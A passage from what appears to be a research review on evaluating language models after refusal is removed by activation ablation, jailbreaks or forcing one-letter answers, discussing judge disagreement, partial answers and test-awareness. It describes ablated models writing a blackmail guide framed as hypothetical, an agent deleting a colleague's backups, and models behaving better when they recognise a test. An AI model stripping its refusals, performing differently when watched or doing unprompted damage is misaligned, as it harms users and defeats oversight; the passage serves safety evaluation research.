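so the model was either complying almost fully or not working. Damage also showed up elsewhere. Removing the direction from the reasoning usually lowered scores on mathematics, science and general reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent of their original value. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from other abilities in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models.

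A model's chain of thought also shows roughly what survives the edit. In one example, an ablated Qwen3-8B writes that blackmail is illegal, then produces a guide to it that it labels hypothetical. In another, an ablated gpt-oss-20b writes that it should avoid instructions people could misuse, then treats the request as fiction and answers it. Both models still describe the request as harmful though they no longer refuse it, as Zhao and colleagues would predict. These are selected examples, though, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

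### The same question with a one-letter answer

Refusal also depends on the form of the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* rewrote the 3,668 questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, so that they also made sense without the options. Without the options, Llama-3.1-8B refused some of the questions in most of ten attempts. When given the options and told to reply with one letter, it almost never refused those same questions, and it answered them correctly about as often as the questions it had never refused.

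The instruction to answer with a single letter mattered more than the options. Llama's refusals usually began with "I". On questions it usually refused in open form, the probability that its reply began with "I" was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and the options. Adding the instruction to answer with a single letter reduced that probability to about 0.05. Telling the model only that exactly one option was correct left it between 0.34 and 0.52.

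The activations were also less aligned with the refusal direction in the multiple-choice versions of these questions. Their cosine with it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with about 0.11 for the open versions. Disabling the attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. This is some evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is small and didn't appear in Qwen3-8B.

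Part of the result also has a more ordinary explanation. A model that follows an instruction to print one letter can't begin with "I". A single letter usually helps a wrongdoer less than an explanation would, so a model could reasonably be less strict about giving one.

A refusal rate therefore applies only to the answer format in which it was measured, and a multiple-choice score does not show whether the model would refuse in conversation. But multiple-choice questions let testers estimate what an unedited model knows without ablating anything. A model that does no better than chance on a sound multiple-choice test may resemble Model C, the earlier example of a model that stops refusing but has no dangerous knowledge.

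### Answers that don't help

After a model stops refusing, its answers are useful only if they are correct. Checking answers about weapons is difficult and dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training models to refuse questions with known answers in harmless subjects, such as mathematics and biology. They then jailbreak the models and grade the answers.

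"The Jailbreak Tax" tested jailbreaks on models made to refuse mathematics questions. All of them got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92 percent. If a model normally solves 80 of 100 problems and a jailbreak lowers its accuracy by 92 percent, it will answer all 100 but get only about 6 right. Someone counting only refusals would consider that attack a complete success. Ablation did much less damage to the benchmark scores that Arditi and colleagues measured, so two attacks with the same effect on refusal can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

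A model that doesn't refuse may also lack the skill to do a harmful task. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested code models on writing vulnerable code. After ablation, none of the models refused much, but the one with 3 billion parameters still scored about 50 to 70 percentage points below the larger ones. It had refused no more than 7 percent of requests before the edit, so there was little refusal for ablation to remove. The study concludes that removing refusal "does not create capability that is missing".

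That conclusion is sound, but the same study describes willingness as an on-off switch, which seems too simple. In the experiments above, reasoning models could refuse or comply with the same request depending on how their reasoning began. Willingness varies between requests and between attempts, and an edit can raise it without making the model fully willing.

Harmful answers are harder to count than refusals because classifiers differ in what they label harmful. Young found that one classifier labelled 75.1 percent of ablated models' non-refusals harmful, while another labelled 55.8 percent. If a tester reports only one of these figures, readers may mistake an effect of the classifier for a property of the model. Yeo and colleagues also found that Llama Guard often gave low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant answers, which can make a broken model look safe.

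### Partial and educational answers

Many answers fall between a refusal and full compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe roughly what their scores correspond to.

| Score | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Declines outright |
| 0.25 | Acknowledges the request but avoids its substance |
| 0.5 | Gives limited help after warnings |
| 0.75 | Gives most of what the user asked for, framed as analysis or caution |
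| 1 | Complies fully |

The 0.4 cut-off counts avoiding the substance as refusing and limited help as complying. That is reasonable, but a single refusal rate doesn't show how much help a model gives. Suppose one ablated model fully answers half of 100 harmful requests and refuses the rest, while another gives limited help with all of them. Both have an average score of 0.5. Their refusal rates are 50 percent and 0, which makes the second model look less safe, even though it gave no complete answers and the first gave 50. Reporting the whole distribution of scores avoids this problem.

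Educational answers are also hard to score, because a good explanation of how phishing works helps people recognise it and may also help someone do it. A judge that checks for refusals counts the explanation against the model, while one that checks for detailed instructions may not. The choice of judge matters for defences that train a model to explain a topic before declining, and for pretraining on rewritten text, since both make such explanations more likely. A more useful score would measure how much the answer adds to what a person could find in an encyclopaedia. Testers would need experts to assess that, at least in dangerous subjects.

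### Behaviour when there is nothing to refuse

Editing refusal can change a model's behaviour on requests it would never have refused. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) had models from two families make decisions with and without abliteration. The original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing. After the edit, the models' optimism shifted as the researchers had predicted. In both families, the length of the models' justifications also changed, and the models used fewer words that express uncertainty. Their stated confidence changed too, but in opposite directions in the two families.

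The researchers describe the changes as collateral damage and doubt that the uncensored models are just speaking more freely. They argue that refusal wasn't suppressing anything on these tasks and that freer speech should have raised confidence in both families. They attribute the reversal to differences between the original models, since both had gone through the same abliteration method.

It is hard to know from only two families how general this is. An imprecise estimate of the direction may also have caused the damage, as it probably caused part of the drop in truthfulness after ablation. Still, a tester who looked only at refusals would have missed all of these changes.

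A refusal rate also doesn't measure harm that nobody asked for. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to free up disk space and the agent deletes a colleague's backups. The request was harmless, so there was nothing to refuse. A model could refuse every harmful request in a benchmark and still do this. Testing for it means giving the model ordinary tasks in which it could do damage and counting how often it does, before and after an edit.

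A model that recognises such a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. To check for this, a tester could take the difference between the model's average activations on obvious tests and on ordinary conversations, ablate that direction instead of the refusal direction, and run the tasks again. Developers have access to the weights, so they could do this in an audit before release.

Suppose the model does damage in 2 of 100 tasks normally and in 12 with the direction removed. That would suggest that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test. But if removing an unrelated direction of similar size raises the count to 5, general disruption could account for 3 of the 10 extra cases. The tester would also have to check what the direction represents. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that Devbunova (2026) found that classifiers trained to separate benchmark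 prompts from chat prompts mostly respond to their format. Removing such a direction might make the model worse at reading multiple-choice questions without affecting its awareness of the test.

### Choosing what to measure

Refusal, harm recognition, harmful output and general disposition each answer a different question about an edited model.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
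|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model still declines | Counts useless answers as failures of safety |
| Harm recognition | Whether activations still distinguish harmful requests | The model may recognise harm and help anyway |
| Harmful output | What an attacker could get | Judges disagree, and good ones are expensive |
| General disposition | How the model behaves without a harmful request | The model may recognise the test, and there is no standard score |

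For someone worried about open-weight models, harmful output matters most, since the attacker wants the answer and doesn't care how the model produced it. The chance of getting one is

P(harmful answer) = P(model answers) × P(answer is usable, given that it answers)

The refusal rate measures only the first factor. Joad and colleagues found that models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as incomplete questions, which is another reason not to treat every lost refusal as a loss of safety.

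The formula omits harm recognition, which protects people only if something acts on it, such as a filter that the host runs or a trained response that doesn't depend on the refusal direction. Harm recognition is therefore more useful for building defences than for scoring them. General disposition needs separate tests, because neither factor in the formula measures whether an agent does harm unprompted.

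Recording refusals alongside harmful output is still useful because it helps explain a low rate of harm. If an ablated model gives few harmful answers because it keeps refusing, an attacker might succeed by removing more directions. If it answers nearly everything but the answers are useless, more ablation probably won't help the attacker.
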